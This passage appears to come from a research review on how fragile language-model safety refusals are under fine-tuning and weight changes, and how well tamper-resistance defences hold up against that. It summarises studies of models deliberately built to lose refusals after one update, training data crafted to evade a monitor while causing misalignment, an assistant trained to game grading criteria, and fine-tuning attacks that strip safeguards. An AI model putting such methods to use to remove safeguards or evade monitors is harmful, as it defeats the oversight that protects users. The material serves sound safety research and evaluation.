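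Larger steps caused no such difficulty. The Llama model built for a step of 0.0001 also collapsed at nine larger step sizes, up to 0.001. It remained unsafe during longer training. After 200 training steps, it gave safe answers to 18.5% of AdvBench requests when trained on the original Alpaca examples and 31.7% when trained on others. Both figures are above the low point of 2% to 4%, so further harmless training undid a little of the damage.

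School mathematics had little effect in the table, but that also seems to depend on the step size. For the models built for a step of 0.001, Bakman and colleagues report a second judge's harmfulness scores, on a scale from 1 to 5. Fragile Llama's average on AdvBench rose from 1.03 to 4.85 after one step on mathematics, while the original Llama's stayed close to 1.1.

To test the second theorem, Bakman and colleagues measured how many random strings of text Llama could learn to hide before an update and reproduce after it. They required the model to give each string a probability of at most 10% before the update and at least 90% after it. The number of strings grew roughly in line with the rank of the LoRA matrices, from rank 2 to rank 16. They describe this as evidence that larger models can hide more. However, they varied only the number of trainable weights in a single model, so the experiment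 provides little evidence about how small and large models differ.

The most important limit is that Bakman and colleagues created the fragility on purpose. They make no claim that it arises in normal training, and their original models barely changed after one step. Ordinary models do lose refusals over longer runs, but that failure is slower and doesn't need to be designed in. The clearest danger is a model that someone has tampered with before publishing its weights. Bakman and colleagues cite Gloaguen and colleagues (2026), who studied dormant behaviour of this kind as an attack. They also cite several studies of models that behave badly only when a user rounds the weights to save memory.

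A second limit is that the fragile language models do not follow the construction in the proof. Their answers are similar but not identical to those of the original models, so a broad enough black-box test might detect them. Bakman and colleagues reply that whoever builds a fragile model can add any fixed benchmark to its training. This answers the concern well for published benchmarks, but less well for a test the builder has never seen. However, the fragile models passed tests on requests that were new to them.

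### Can developers screen the training data instead?

If a model's answers cannot rule out fragility, a developer might check the data used for each update. These checks catch openly harmful examples, but two studies from late 2026 found gaps in them. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a deliberately one-sided stress test at Anthropic. A Claude model wrote training data that passed a monitor similar to Anthropic's own and still made a small research model misaligned. Anthropic's own monitor is only one of its several defences, and the company never deployed the resulting models.

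A developer could go further and train a test copy on a suspect dataset. This can also give false reassurance, because bad data can have a stronger effect when diluted with clean data. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on examples of an assistant gaming the criteria used to grade its work, each with a system prompt that asked for this. When they then asked the model unrelated questions under the same prompt, 6.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 4.3% before fine-tuning. When they replaced 80% of the examples with clean ones that had an ordinary system prompt, the figure rose to 15.7%.

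The clean examples also made the behaviour conditional. Under an ordinary assistant prompt, only 4.5% of the answers were misaligned, so a safety test that used this prompt would have found nothing unusual. Clarke and colleagues suggest that when the odd prompt and the task always occur together, as in the first dataset, the model could link the bad behaviour to either one. Clean examples of the same task without the odd prompt remove this ambiguity, and the model links the behaviour to the prompt.

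A harmless version of the experiment gave a much larger effect. The suspect data were 5,000 lists of numbers that a model told to answer in German had written in reply to a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words, and a model trained on them alone never answered in German. After Clarke and colleagues added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users, the model answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Training on only the first 5,000 lists for the same number of steps did not produce this effect, so the extra training does not explain the change.

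The misalignment result is less secure than the German one. It comes from three runs per setting, and Clarke and colleagues report each run at its worst point. Most of their experiments used LoRA on two small models, with purpose-built data. The effect of the clean data also depended on how closely they resembled the suspect data. When general instructions from Alpaca replaced the original clean data, the rate of misaligned answers was 9.7%. With school mathematics it was 6.0%, no higher than with the suspect data alone. But a single clear counterexample is enough to show that a dataset that does no harm by itself may still do harm in a mixture. A developer therefore needs to test the complete training dataset.

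Conditional behaviour of this kind is, in principle, easier to find than the fragility that Bakman and colleagues built, because it is already present in the finished model. A black-box test will reveal it if the tester happens to use the right prompt. A prompt that only resembled the original one produced misaligned answers 9.5% of the time, compared with 5.0% in the untrained model. With the fragility that Bakman and colleagues built, there may be no such prompt until someone changes the weights.

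### What do static and post-update tests each establish?

A static evaluation measures how the model behaves with its present weights, which is what matters to people who use a model that nobody will modify. If a model refuses all of 520 harmful requests, a tester can be 95% confident that it would comply with fewer than about 0.6% of requests drawn from the same source. A poor result is also reason enough to reject a model, whatever might happen to it later. But a good result doesn't guarantee that the model will stay safe after its next update, and the Mistral comparison shows that the more fragile model can score better.

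A post-update evaluation applies the next update to a copy of the model and measures the effect directly. One step on ordinary Alpaca examples would have exposed the models that Bakman and colleagues built to be fragile to steps of 0.0001. Taking the step requires little compute compared with repeating the safety tests.

The result applies only to the updates that the tester tried. Someone who tested only a step of 0.0001 on school mathematics would have approved fragile Llama, and someone who checked its honesty after a step on Dolly would have noticed almost nothing. A good result after one step is also weak evidence about a customer's fine-tuning run of several hundred steps, which can weaken refusal even in a model that nobody has tampered with. Even if the model passes, the updated copy is itself a finished model, so the first theorem applies to it too, and its answers can't certify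 that it will survive another update.

The theorems do not rule out tests that examine the weights. In the two-weight example, the gradient with respect to the weights is about seven times as large for the lopsided model as for the balanced one, and a tester with access to the weights could calculate this before any update. Bakman and colleagues call for such evaluations, but measurements on real language models are not yet dependable. For example, Springer and colleagues' overlap score did not clearly track harm after LoRA fine-tuning.

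## How is the worst small change found, and do defences survive it?

A post-update evaluation covers only the updates that the tester tried, so a developer who wants to know how bad an update could be has to search for the worst one. Engineers similarly look for the flaw that weakens a shell most. For language models, the search is also needed to test a defence, because several defences that looked strong in their designers' experiments failed when other researchers repeated those experiments with small changes.

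### Searching within a budget

Let s(δ) be the share of harmful requests that a model refuses after a perturbation δ. The search for the worst perturbation is

minimise s(δ) over all δ in B, with c(δ) ≥ c₀

Here B is the perturbation budget, which limits the kind and size of change. It might allow any change to the weights of up to 1% of their norm, or any fine-tuning run on up to 100 examples. The second condition keeps the changed model's general ability, c(δ), above a minimum, c₀. Without it, the search could return a useless model that refuses nothing because it writes gibberish.

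A tester can try only some of the perturbations in B, so the lowest refusal rate they find may be higher than the true minimum but never lower. A search that misses the worst case therefore makes the model look safer than it is. If the worst of 50 fine-tuning runs leaves a model refusing 80% of harmful requests, the true minimum could be 79% or 5%.

A guarantee requires a proven lower bound on s(δ) that holds everywhere in B. Random trials cannot provide one. If a model stays safe under each of 300 random perturbations, a tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of random perturbations would break it, but an adversary may still find one that does. Testing every region of B is also infeasible, because just two test points along each of 100 directions would give about 10³⁰ combinations.

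One way to prove a bound is to show that the score can fall by at most K for each unit that the weights move. Then for every perturbation no larger than ε,

s(δ) ≥ s(0) − Kε

This is hard for a language model. A tiny change may switch an answer from refusal to compliance and make the refusal rate jump, so the proof has to use a smoother measure, such as the probability that a reply begins with a refusal. K can also become very large, because each layer may amplify the change from the layer before. If the best provable limit on amplification were a factor of 1.5 per layer, the limit for 32 layers would be about 430,000. The guarantee would then cover only tiny perturbations, even if the network amplified real changes far less. Testers therefore rely on searches, and a good result is weak evidence unless they searched hard.

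### Changing the weights as a test

Prompt testing has the same weakness, since the worst answer a tester finds may not be the worst the model can give. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to improve on prompt testing by also changing models' weights or internal activity. They borrowed the idea from engineers, who test critical structures under more stress than they expect in use.

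They studied unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model, here knowledge of dangerous biology. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and saved eight snapshots of each. Adding one published model brought the total to 65. They ran 11 attacks on every model, five that change the prompt and six that change the weights or activations. The table gives scores for the original model and four of the methods on a multiple-choice test of the unwanted knowledge, where guessing scores 25%. The last column is a separate rating of the model's written answers before any attack.

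| Model | No attack | Strongest prompt attack | Strongest attack on weights or activations | Written answers, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| Random misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| Tamper attack resistance (TAR) | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

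Representation rerouting looked almost perfect when tested only with prompts, but fine-tuning for no more than 16 steps undid most of its effect. A single fine-tuning step raised the score by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods. TAR held up best, but the model trained with it could barely write fluent text.

Fine-tuning attacks also gave a fairly conservative estimate of what prompt attacks could achieve. The better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack in 64 of the 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute contributed a private prompt attack that most of the team had not seen, and fine-tuning matched or beat it in 60 models. The five exceptions mean that fine-tuning does not give a strict upper bound on prompt attacks. All 65 models were made from one original model using a handful of methods, so they are much less independent than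 65 unrelated models would be.

Different attacks tended to succeed on the same models. Three factors accounted for 89% of the variation in their success, so a few varied attacks may reveal much of what a larger set would. When Che and colleagues used four attacks to predict the worst result from prompts, including attacks on the weights or activations raised the correlation from 0.77 to 0.83, a useful but modest gain.

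### OpenAI's search before a release

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe a search that OpenAI ran before publishing the weights of its gpt-oss model. They limited the search by the adversary's resources rather than by distance in weight space. They assumed an adversary who had technical expertise, strong training tools and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

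Researchers first trained the model to comply with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero while it kept its general ability, so refusal training offered no protection against someone able to train the model further. The more important question was how much harm the model could do without refusals. To find out, the researchers trained further versions to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

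In biology, the resulting model scored lower than OpenAI's o3 on all but one internal test and about the same on average in outside tests. It scored slightly higher than the other open models on some tests. The cybersecurity training made little difference, and that version also scored lower than o3. OpenAI had rated o3 below its "High" risk threshold in both fields, and these results contributed to its decision to publish the weights.

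Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that a better search might have found more. Their training sets were fairly small, their tools were simple, and they did not try further pre-training. They also left the rival open models unmodified, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was. The comparison with o3 dates from August 2025. They warn that a series of releases could add up to a serious risk even if each adds little. Even so, the study went further than usual. A month earlier, *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) had found no sign in public disclosures that leading developers of open models tested them rigorously after removing the safeguards.

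### Defences in the training data

The simplest defence, which dates from 2023, is to mix a few percent of safety examples into the fine-tuning data. Training on a small number of them afterwards also works, as Guo and colleagues found when they repaired damaged models. This is a good defence for a customer who wants the model to stay safe, but an adversary will leave the safety examples out.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, propose filtering dangerous material out of the pre-training data. If a model never learned the material, a short fine-tuning run can't uncover it. The forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* calls this the biggest advance so far in resistance to tampering.

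OpenAI's results with partial filtering were less encouraging. It had filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's pre-training data and roughly halved several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, which was developed without these cuts, after training both to stop refusing. The two models did about equally well on biology and on general tests, so the filtering had no obvious benefit and did no obvious harm to general performance. This is weak evidence against stricter filtering, because a model may learn the same facts from the half that remains, and the two models differed in other ways.

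Filtering protects only against requests that depend on the missing knowledge, so it would not stop a model from writing a threatening letter. An adversary with enough money could also restore that knowledge by further pre-training the model on the missing documents. Wallace and colleagues suggest this as one of the improvements for future searches.

### Protecting refusal during fine-tuning

One defence is for whoever runs the fine-tuning to limit how much it changes the first few tokens of each answer. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, this prevented most of the damage from harmful examples. The other method in the paper was to train the model before release to return to refusal partway through a harmful answer, which gave much weaker protection against fine-tuning on harmful examples.

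RefusalGuard, from Asif and Amiri, protects the directions in a model's internal activity that produce refusal. It freezes the weights and trains small edits to the activity instead. During training it adds a penalty to the ordinary training error:

penalty = λ × average of ‖P(h′ − h)‖²

Here h is the internal state before an edit and h′ is the state after it. P keeps only the part of the change along the refusal directions, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Changes in other directions are not penalised, so the model can still learn its new task.

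After training on ten harmful examples, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct complied with 0.9% of AdvBench requests under RefusalGuard and 70.5% under ordinary LoRA. The compliance rates under two other methods that work on internal activity were 12% and 23%. But RefusalGuard lowered Llama's score on school mathematics to 67%, compared with 76% under LoRA, and lowered Gemma-2-9B's score by about ten points.

There is some doubt about Asif and Amiri's safety result. They also list what appears to be the share of answers with the highest harmfulness score, which is 21% for Llama on AdvBench. That is hard to reconcile with a refusal rate of 99%, unless the two measures cover different sets of answers.

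RefusalGuard works only if the person doing the fine-tuning uses it, so someone who has the weights and wants a harmful model can use ordinary fine-tuning instead. But a company that sells fine-tuning as a service can apply RefusalGuard's penalty to every run, including malicious ones.

### Safeguards meant to resist tampering

A developer who publishes a model's weights cannot control later training, so any protection has to be in the weights already. Two well-known attempts at this are TAR and RepNoise. TAR, which Tamirisa and colleagues (2025) describe in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, first scrambles the model's internal response to hazardous text, then simulates fine-tuning attacks and adjusts the weights so that the safeguard survives them. They report that adversaries could not remove the safeguard even after hundreds of training steps. *Representation Noising*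 (2024) introduced RepNoise, which pushes the model's internal activity on harmful questions towards random noise, and reports that the model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

Qi, Wei and colleagues repeated these tests in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). For RepNoise, they used the published model, code, data and settings, and changed only the order of the training examples, which the original code had kept fixed. They ran each test five times. At two of the three learning rates, the worst run left the protected model almost as harmful as an unprotected one.

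TAR failed in the same way. The protected model began at about 25% on the dangerous-biology test, no better than guessing. In each of the three attack settings Qi and colleagues repeated, at least one of five runs raised the score above 60%, close to the original model's score. The scores Tamirisa and colleagues had reported were within the range of the five runs, but at the end favourable to TAR.

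Che and colleagues found a worst score of 36% for TAR, but they fine-tuned for at most 16 steps, while Qi and colleagues fine-tuned for 1,000. The two groups tested different copies of the model, which may explain part of the gap between their results, but Che and colleagues would have missed any failure that needed more than 16 steps.

Other small changes to the test also reversed the conclusions. Both defences generally did worse when Qi and colleagues replaced the original training program with a widely used one. An early version of TAR appeared to have forgotten the dangerous material, but it scored more than 45% on questions about it when they used the model's usual chat format and read its full answers. A later version no longer had this weakness, but it had become overcautious about harmless biology questions and answered some harmful requests that the original Llama refused.

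Neither defence had removed what it was meant to remove. TAR's score largely recovered after fine-tuning on text that contained none of the hazardous knowledge. RepNoise lost most of its protection after training on just 100 harmless examples that researchers had chosen or written to weaken refusal. Qi and colleagues suspect that when TAR did work, it was because the first few training steps became unstable and damaged the model. In runs that stayed stable, most of the protection disappeared.

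Averaging results across attacks can also hide a failure. Tamirisa and colleagues reported TAR's average performance against 28 attacks, most of them variations on the same fine-tuning method. An adversary needs only one attack that works, and their results included a LoRA attack that largely broke the safeguard.

Chance can even change which of two defences looks better. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reports harm scores for RepNoise and a newer method, BECON, after the same attack with three random seeds:

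| Defence | First seed | Second seed | Third seed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepNoise | 15.7 | 44.4 | 36.9 | 32.3 |
| BECON | 27.5 | 24.6 | 24.6 | 25.6 |

RepNoise would look much safer if judged on the first seed alone. Its creators had already acknowledged that it was very sensitive to the seed and other settings.

### Training for longer

An adversary who has the weights can also keep training the model. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) reviewed 15 defences in *A Few Steps Further* and found that each one is designed for a limited kind of attack. A real attack need not stay within those limits. Some of the defences train the model to stay safe under the worst small perturbation within a fixed size, which builds the search described above into training. Others simulate a short attack, remove useful structure from the model's response to harmful requests, or try to make harmful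 training destroy the model's general ability.

They tested six of the defences on four models at three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs. Each run trained on the same 9,000 harmful examples for three epochs. They measured harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 1 at 21 points during training. All 72 models were more harmful at the end than at the start, by an average of 0.37.

This count alone doesn't show that the defences were useless, because the smallest increase was only 0.02. The comparison with unprotected models is stronger evidence. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six protected models finished with harmfulness between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the unprotected one. In most runs, harmfulness also began to rise at about the same stage as in the unprotected model, so the defences often did little to delay it.

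The combination of Zephyr and a defence called VAA did much better, with harmfulness never exceeding 0.07. However, the defended model scored only 0.43 on general tests before the attack, compared with 0.66 for the unprotected version. On Qwen3, VAA allowed more harm, but by the end the model's general score had dropped to about the level of guessing, so an adversary would have gained little. CTRAP is designed to cause this kind of collapse, but on Zephyr the general score fell only from 0.57 to 0.50, while harmfulness rose from 0.03 to 0.52.

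Zloczower and colleagues used one seed per run, so some of the differences between defences may be due to chance. They also used the same attack against every defence. An adaptive evaluation, which tailors attacks to how each defence works, could only make the worst case look worse.

Some attacks on open models need no fine-tuning. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, used such attacks to raise the harmful-compliance rates of protected models from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that testing only for resistance to harmful fine-tuning is not enough, since users can manipulate a model's prompts or internal activity with less effort. *TamperBench* (2026) collects many kinds of attack and defence in one toolkit and measures both harmfulness and general ability. A shared toolkit makes defences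 easier to compare, but designers can still tailor a defence to a fixed set of attacks.

### Repairing a model afterwards

Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, repair refusal by correcting the weights directly. Their method, SPECTRA, first finds the refusal direction, r, in the original safety-trained model. It then changes a few weight matrices in the fine-tuned copy so that a layer's output h becomes

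h′ = h + α(rᵀΠh)r

Here Π keeps the part of the output that is typical of harmful requests, and α sets the strength of the correction. The formula adds more of the refusal direction when the output resembles the model's output for harmful requests. With α = 0.01, it would add 0.5 of the refusal direction for a harmful request with rᵀΠh = 50, and 0.05 for a harmless one with rᵀΠh = 5.

They tested SPECTRA on five published models that others had fine-tuned for medicine, law or finance. The table gives harmful-compliance rates before and after the correction. The last column is for an attack that searches automatically for effective prompts.

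| Model | Plain harmful requests | Harmful requests in the model's own field | Optimised prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, medicine | 0% → 0% | 28.8% → 11.6% | 31% → 6% |
| Llama-2, law | 0% → 0% | 17.0% → 6.5% | 66% → 43% |
| Llama-2, finance | 0% → 0% | 8.5% → 7.1% | 62% → 47% |
| Gemma-2, medicine | 1% → 0% | 20.0% → 5.4% | 36% → 0% |
| Gemma-2, finance | 21% → 0% | 71.8% → 7.0% | 66% → 1% |

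Only the Gemma finance model had clearly stopped refusing plain requests, and SPECTRA fully restored its refusals. SPECTRA's other gains were on specialised requests and optimised prompts, where it worked much better for Gemma than for Llama.

The correction had small side effects. On 1,000 harmless instructions, it changed the rate of false refusals by −0.8 to +1.3 percentage points, while five other methods raised the rate by 7.5 to 94 points on average. General ability hardly changed in most models, and the largest drop was five points, for the Gemma finance model on a reading test. Chhabra and colleagues tuned the correction separately for each model, so a developer may need to do the same to get results this good.

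The original model's refusal direction worked better than the one they found in the fine-tuned model. In the medical Llama model, they traced most of the weakening of the refusal signal to layers before the one they corrected. This seems to conflict with Guo and colleagues' view that ordinary fine-tuning mainly disrupts the final layers, although the two groups studied different models.

Chhabra and colleagues expect that well-adapted attacks could get round the correction. SPECTRA also doesn't stop the weights from changing later, so further training could weaken refusal again. It is a repair for accidental damage, and a developer would have to recheck the model after every update.

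### Accidents and adversaries

The defences that work best against accidental damage all rely on the customer's cooperation. The customer can add safety examples, use RefusalGuard, or repair the model afterwards. LoRA also helps, but less reliably in longer runs. Most of the evidence comes from models with fewer than 10 billion weights, but it is strong enough to justify using these methods and testing the updated model. A company that controls its own fine-tuning service can apply many of these methods even when customers would rather avoid them.

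No safeguard that researchers have tested hard reliably stops a determined adversary who has the weights and wants to keep the model useful. The two that came closest, TAR in short attacks and VAA on Zephyr, had already made the model much less capable. Strict filtering of pre-training data is the most promising alternative for dangerous knowledge, because it does not depend on hiding what the model has already learned.

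A defence that only slows an adversary down may still be useful if its makers say how much it can withstand. Qi and colleagues give the example of burglary ratings for safes, where TL-15 certifies that a safe can resist an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes.

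## Does the comparison with shell buckling hold?

Applying safety margins from shell design to models would make sense only if the two fail in similar ways. They do in several respects, but current theories predict that they respond in opposite ways to very small flaws, and it is unclear what counts as the load on a model.

No published work seems to apply buckling theory or knockdown factors to the safety of neural networks. The closest mechanical analogy comes from Ji and colleagues, who compare datasets to springs that stretch in proportion to force (Hooke's law). Such springs never collapse, so the analogy leaves out sudden failure. The online essay *The Buckling World Hypothesis* uses a buckling ruler to illustrate how technology could destabilise societies, but one reader doubted that the analogy was close enough to teach anything.

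*A Physics-informed Neural Network Approach for Robust Buckling Load Prediction* (2026) describes a network that estimates the strength of cone-shaped shells and is penalised in training for any estimate above the theoretical buckling load. *A Hybrid Gaussian Process-Extreme Gradient Boosting Machine Learning Framework* (2026) applies machine learning to the knockdown factors of spherical caps. No formula gives the strength of an ideal model, so nobody could penalise overestimates of refusal in the same way, and a knockdown factor for a model would have to start from a measured score.

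### What do models and shells have in common?

Like a shell, trained safety behaviour can fail abruptly. Peng and colleagues found this when they moved models' weights in random directions, and Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Pre-training and Fine-tuning from Loss Landscape Perspective*, found the same in three newer models with 7 to 8 billion weights. Refusal, mathematics, coding and general knowledge all held nearly steady as the noise grew, then collapsed. But the effect of Kaya's rounding errors grew gradually, so failure is not always abrupt.

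Engineers explain sudden collapse with bifurcation theory, the mathematics of how a system's stable states appear and disappear as some quantity changes. Researchers have also applied it to neural networks, though not to refusal. *Bifurcations and loss jumps in RNN training* (2023) reports that the error of recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, can jump when training crosses a bifurcation. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) concerns networks that suddenly start to generalise long after memorising their training data. It attributes this change to random noise, which eventually carries the network over a barrier between two stable states, much as a knock can make a loaded shell collapse. However, *The Non-Linearity Perturbation Threshold* (2026) describes a network whose error changed smoothly through a bifurcation,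 so a bifurcation need not cause a visible failure.

Good performance in the ideal state can also mislead in both fields. Ribs on the outside of a cylinder raise its calculated strength but may make it more sensitive to flaws. Similarly, the fragile Mistral model that Bakman and colleagues built passed more safety tests than the ordinary one. However, real shells always have flaws, while many people use a model exactly as its developer released it, so the model's score before any perturbation is the relevant one for them.

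Results also vary between cylindrical shells of the same design, and between fine-tuning runs that differ only in the random seed. Engineers record the load at which each shell fails, but Fraser and colleagues fixed the amount of training and recorded how often the model complied. Measuring how much training it takes to break refusal with each seed would give a closer comparison.

### How much does direction matter?

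Under Koiter's law, only the part of a flaw that matches the buckling pattern weakens the shell. Direction matters at least as much in a model. Chen and colleagues found that random directions in weight space gave nearly identical results, with a wide safe region. When they searched for the worst direction, the smallest step they tested along it destroyed all four abilities in all three models.

Fine-tuning fell between these extremes. In Qwen2.5-7B, the direction of an official update, which Chen and colleagues treat as training on data similar to the original, behaved much like a random one. The safe region was narrower in the direction of training on Alpaca, and narrowest in the direction of ten steps of training on harmful AdvBench data. After those ten steps, the model replied with phrases like "Sure, here is" but gave no factual answers. An adversary who wants a useful model would have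 to avoid such directions, so the worst direction available to that adversary may be less extreme.

The gap between typical and worst-case damage seems much wider for models than for shells. Accidental flaws alone made some early test cylinders fail at 10% to 15% of the classical load, but models can tolerate a lot of random noise. Chen and colleagues prove a limit on how much of this tolerance carries over to the worst direction:

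score after fine-tuning ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise added to each weight, p is the average score with that noise, and r is the distance that fine-tuning moves the weights. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. For Qwen2.5-7B on AdvBench, noise with σ = 0.003 left performance nearly unchanged, although across 7 billion weights it moves the model a total distance of about 250. If p is 0.9 at that noise level, the guaranteed score is 0.61 when r is 0.003 and 0.24 when r is 0.006. The guarantee therefore becomes weak at a distance tens of thousands of times shorter than the random move. It may be very loose, and it applies to the average score of fine-tuned copies with fresh noise added.

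Shell engineers can learn a lot from a sample of ordinary specimens, because ordinary flaws seriously weaken a shell. Researchers can learn much less from a sample of randomly perturbed models.

### Do small flaws have the same effect?

Koiter's law and the curvature theory in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* predict opposite responses to small perturbations. The table shows what share of a small loss remains with a smaller flaw in the shell or less fine-tuning. It treats the curvature theory's lower bound as exact.

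| Theory | Loss grows as | Loss left after halving | Loss left after cutting to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell, Koiter's law | flaw size to the power 2/3 | 63% | 22% |
| Cylinder with ring-shaped flaws | square root of flaw size | 71% | 32% |
| Model, training pushes into sensitive directions from the start | square of training time | 25% | 1% |
| Model, training curves into them later | fourth power of training time | 6% | 0.01% |

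Halving the flaw cuts the shell's loss of strength by a factor of about 1.6, while halving the training time cuts the model's predicted loss of safety by a factor of as much as 16. A shell therefore loses strength fastest while the flaw is still tiny. Shortening a fine-tuning run would help a developer far more than extra precision would help a manufacturer, but the developer would get less warning because most of the predicted damage comes late. Random changes to the weights also do almost no harm at first. Springer and colleagues calculate that the average loss grows as the square of the distance moved, divided by the number of weights.

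Part of the contrast comes from what the theories measure. Springer and colleagues define safety as the average log-probability that the model gives to safe replies. They assume that the original model is already optimal, so this average starts at its maximum. A smooth curve is flat at its maximum, so very small changes to the model barely lower the average, whereas Koiter's curve has a sharp peak at zero flaw size.

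Log-likelihood can fall smoothly while the refusal rate drops suddenly. Suppose a model always chooses its most likely opening, and training lowers the probability of a refusal from 99% to 51%. The log-likelihood falls by 0.66, but the model still refuses every time. If the probability then falls to 49%, the log-likelihood drops by only 0.04 more, but the model now complies every time. Springer and colleagues therefore argue that apparently sudden failures are smooth quartic declines. This effect could explain some of those failures, but the quartic law is still untested.

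A shell's response also looks different if the load stays fixed while the flaw grows. With b = −1 in Koiter's law, a shell carrying half its classical load collapses when the flaw reaches about 0.27 wall thicknesses. Smaller flaws only make it deflect a little more. At 90% of the classical load, a flaw of about 0.014 wall thicknesses is enough to cause collapse. Measuring shells this way would show a safe region followed by a sudden collapse, as Peng and colleagues saw in models.

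The shell and model curves are therefore not yet on the same scale. Engineers find the load at which each flawed shell fails, while most researchers give perturbed models a fixed set of requests and count the failures. The model measurements so far also leave the shape of the curve uncertain. In the worst direction Chen and colleagues found, the damage was already complete at the first point they tested. Kaya's rounding errors had an effect roughly proportional to their size, which fits neither law.

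### What is the load on a refusal?

The load could be the difficulty or pressure of a request. A plain harmful request would be a light load, and a disguised or persuasive one would be heavier. In tests by Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues, the fine-tuned Llama-2 models complied with none of the plain requests but often complied with optimised prompts, so testing with plain requests alone would have revealed no problem.

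A load also needs a scale, and one possibility is the number of harmful words already written at the start of the model's reply, which a tester can increase in small steps. In Qi and colleagues' tests of Llama-2-7B-Chat, most of the effect came from the first five tokens. This scale would not capture persuasion or disguise, and a model might resist one kind of pressure but not another. Engineers likewise treat end compression and outside pressure on a shell as separate loads.

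If pressure acts like a load, smaller perturbations should break refusal as the pressure rises. In a shell, the energy barrier against collapse shrinks as the load increases. Thompson and colleagues report that the calculated barriers for a compressed cylinder and a pressurised sphere follow nearly the same curve once rescaled. No comparable curve seems to exist for models, even for one kind of pressure.

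Every shell fails under enough load, so failure under extreme pressure isn't a defect by itself. In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, alignment researcher Quintin Pope similarly argues that extreme pain, starvation or exhaustion could make anyone act badly, however moral they are. Pope thinks the important question is whether a person or an AI steers away from such situations. A shell can't do this, which further limits the comparison.

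### Does the damage level off?

The strength of a dimpled spherical shell stops falling once the dimple is deep enough. *Knockdown Factor for the Buckling of Spherical Shells Containing Large-Amplitude Geometric Defects* reports simulations in which this minimum strength depended only on the dimple's width and the ratio of the shell's radius to its thickness. An engineer can therefore estimate the minimum strength from those two quantities without knowing the dimple's depth.

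The nearest equivalent in a model might be its behaviour before safety training. Ji and colleagues' results with unsafe examples fit this idea, since safety dropped quickly at first and then levelled off. But other results do not fit a fixed floor. In Qi and colleagues' tests, six steps of training on harmful examples raised the Llama-2 chat model's compliance rate well above the base model's, while more than 600 steps on dialogue summaries left it far below. Where the damage levels off seems to depend on the training data.

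A plateau in compliance may also mean only that the model already answers nearly every harmful request in the test, so its score can't get much worse. Such a model has little refusal left, whereas a sphere with a deep dimple still carries about a fifth of its classical load.

### Who chooses the flaw?

Flaws in a manufactured shell arise by accident and aren't chosen to weaken it as much as possible. A knockdown factor based on past shells can therefore remain valid for future ones, as long as the manufacturing process stays similar. The closest match for a model is ordinary fine-tuning, where the customer chooses the data for some purpose other than weakening safety. In a blog post about the fragile models from Bakman and colleagues' study, *LLM Misalignment Can Be One Gradient Step Away*, one of the researchers writes that they think such extreme fragility is unlikely to arise by accident,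 but calls for research to check.

An adversary can look for the most damaging change and adapt when a developer blocks it. Pope makes this point about computer security, where a defence that stops 99% of new attacks may soon stop almost none. Pope thinks training has no adversary of this kind, although some users of the finished model will be adversarial. By this reasoning, statistics from ordinary fine-tuning could support a safety margin against accidents but not against attacks.

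Models are easier to test repeatedly than many shells because they can be copied. In tests on drink cans under a fixed load, buckling destroyed the can. Silicone shells can spring back for another test, but a rocket tank can't. A developer can copy a model's weights, fine-tune the copy until refusal fails, delete it and start again from the same weights. Given enough computing time, the developer can try hundreds of flaws on the same model. Abramian, Virot and colleagues (2020) note in *Nondestructive Prediction of the Buckling Load of Imperfect Shells* that predicting the strength of a particular shell requires complete knowledge of its flaws. A model's developer knows every weight exactly, but there is no reliable theory for turning that knowledge into a prediction.

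### Do engineering analogies mislead?

Pope objects to importing intuitions from rocket science or computer security into machine learning, where many results surprise even specialists. Pope compares machine learning to quantum mechanics, where thinking of particles as bouncing balls leads to wrong conclusions. The two scaling laws support this objection, because the curvature theory predicts that the first small update does the least damage, while someone reasoning from shells would expect it to do the most.

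The objection is weaker if we borrow only a way of measuring. Abramian and colleagues designed a test that probes the side of a loaded cylinder, based on an idea from research on water pipes, where a large enough disturbance can make smooth flow turbulent. The probing revealed the cylinders' strength without destroying them, even though water and metal obey different equations. NASA's knockdown curve also relies mainly on test results, not on a theory of why each cylinder failed. Similarly, a developer could measure the weakest result among many updated copies of a model without assuming that refusals fail the way shells do.

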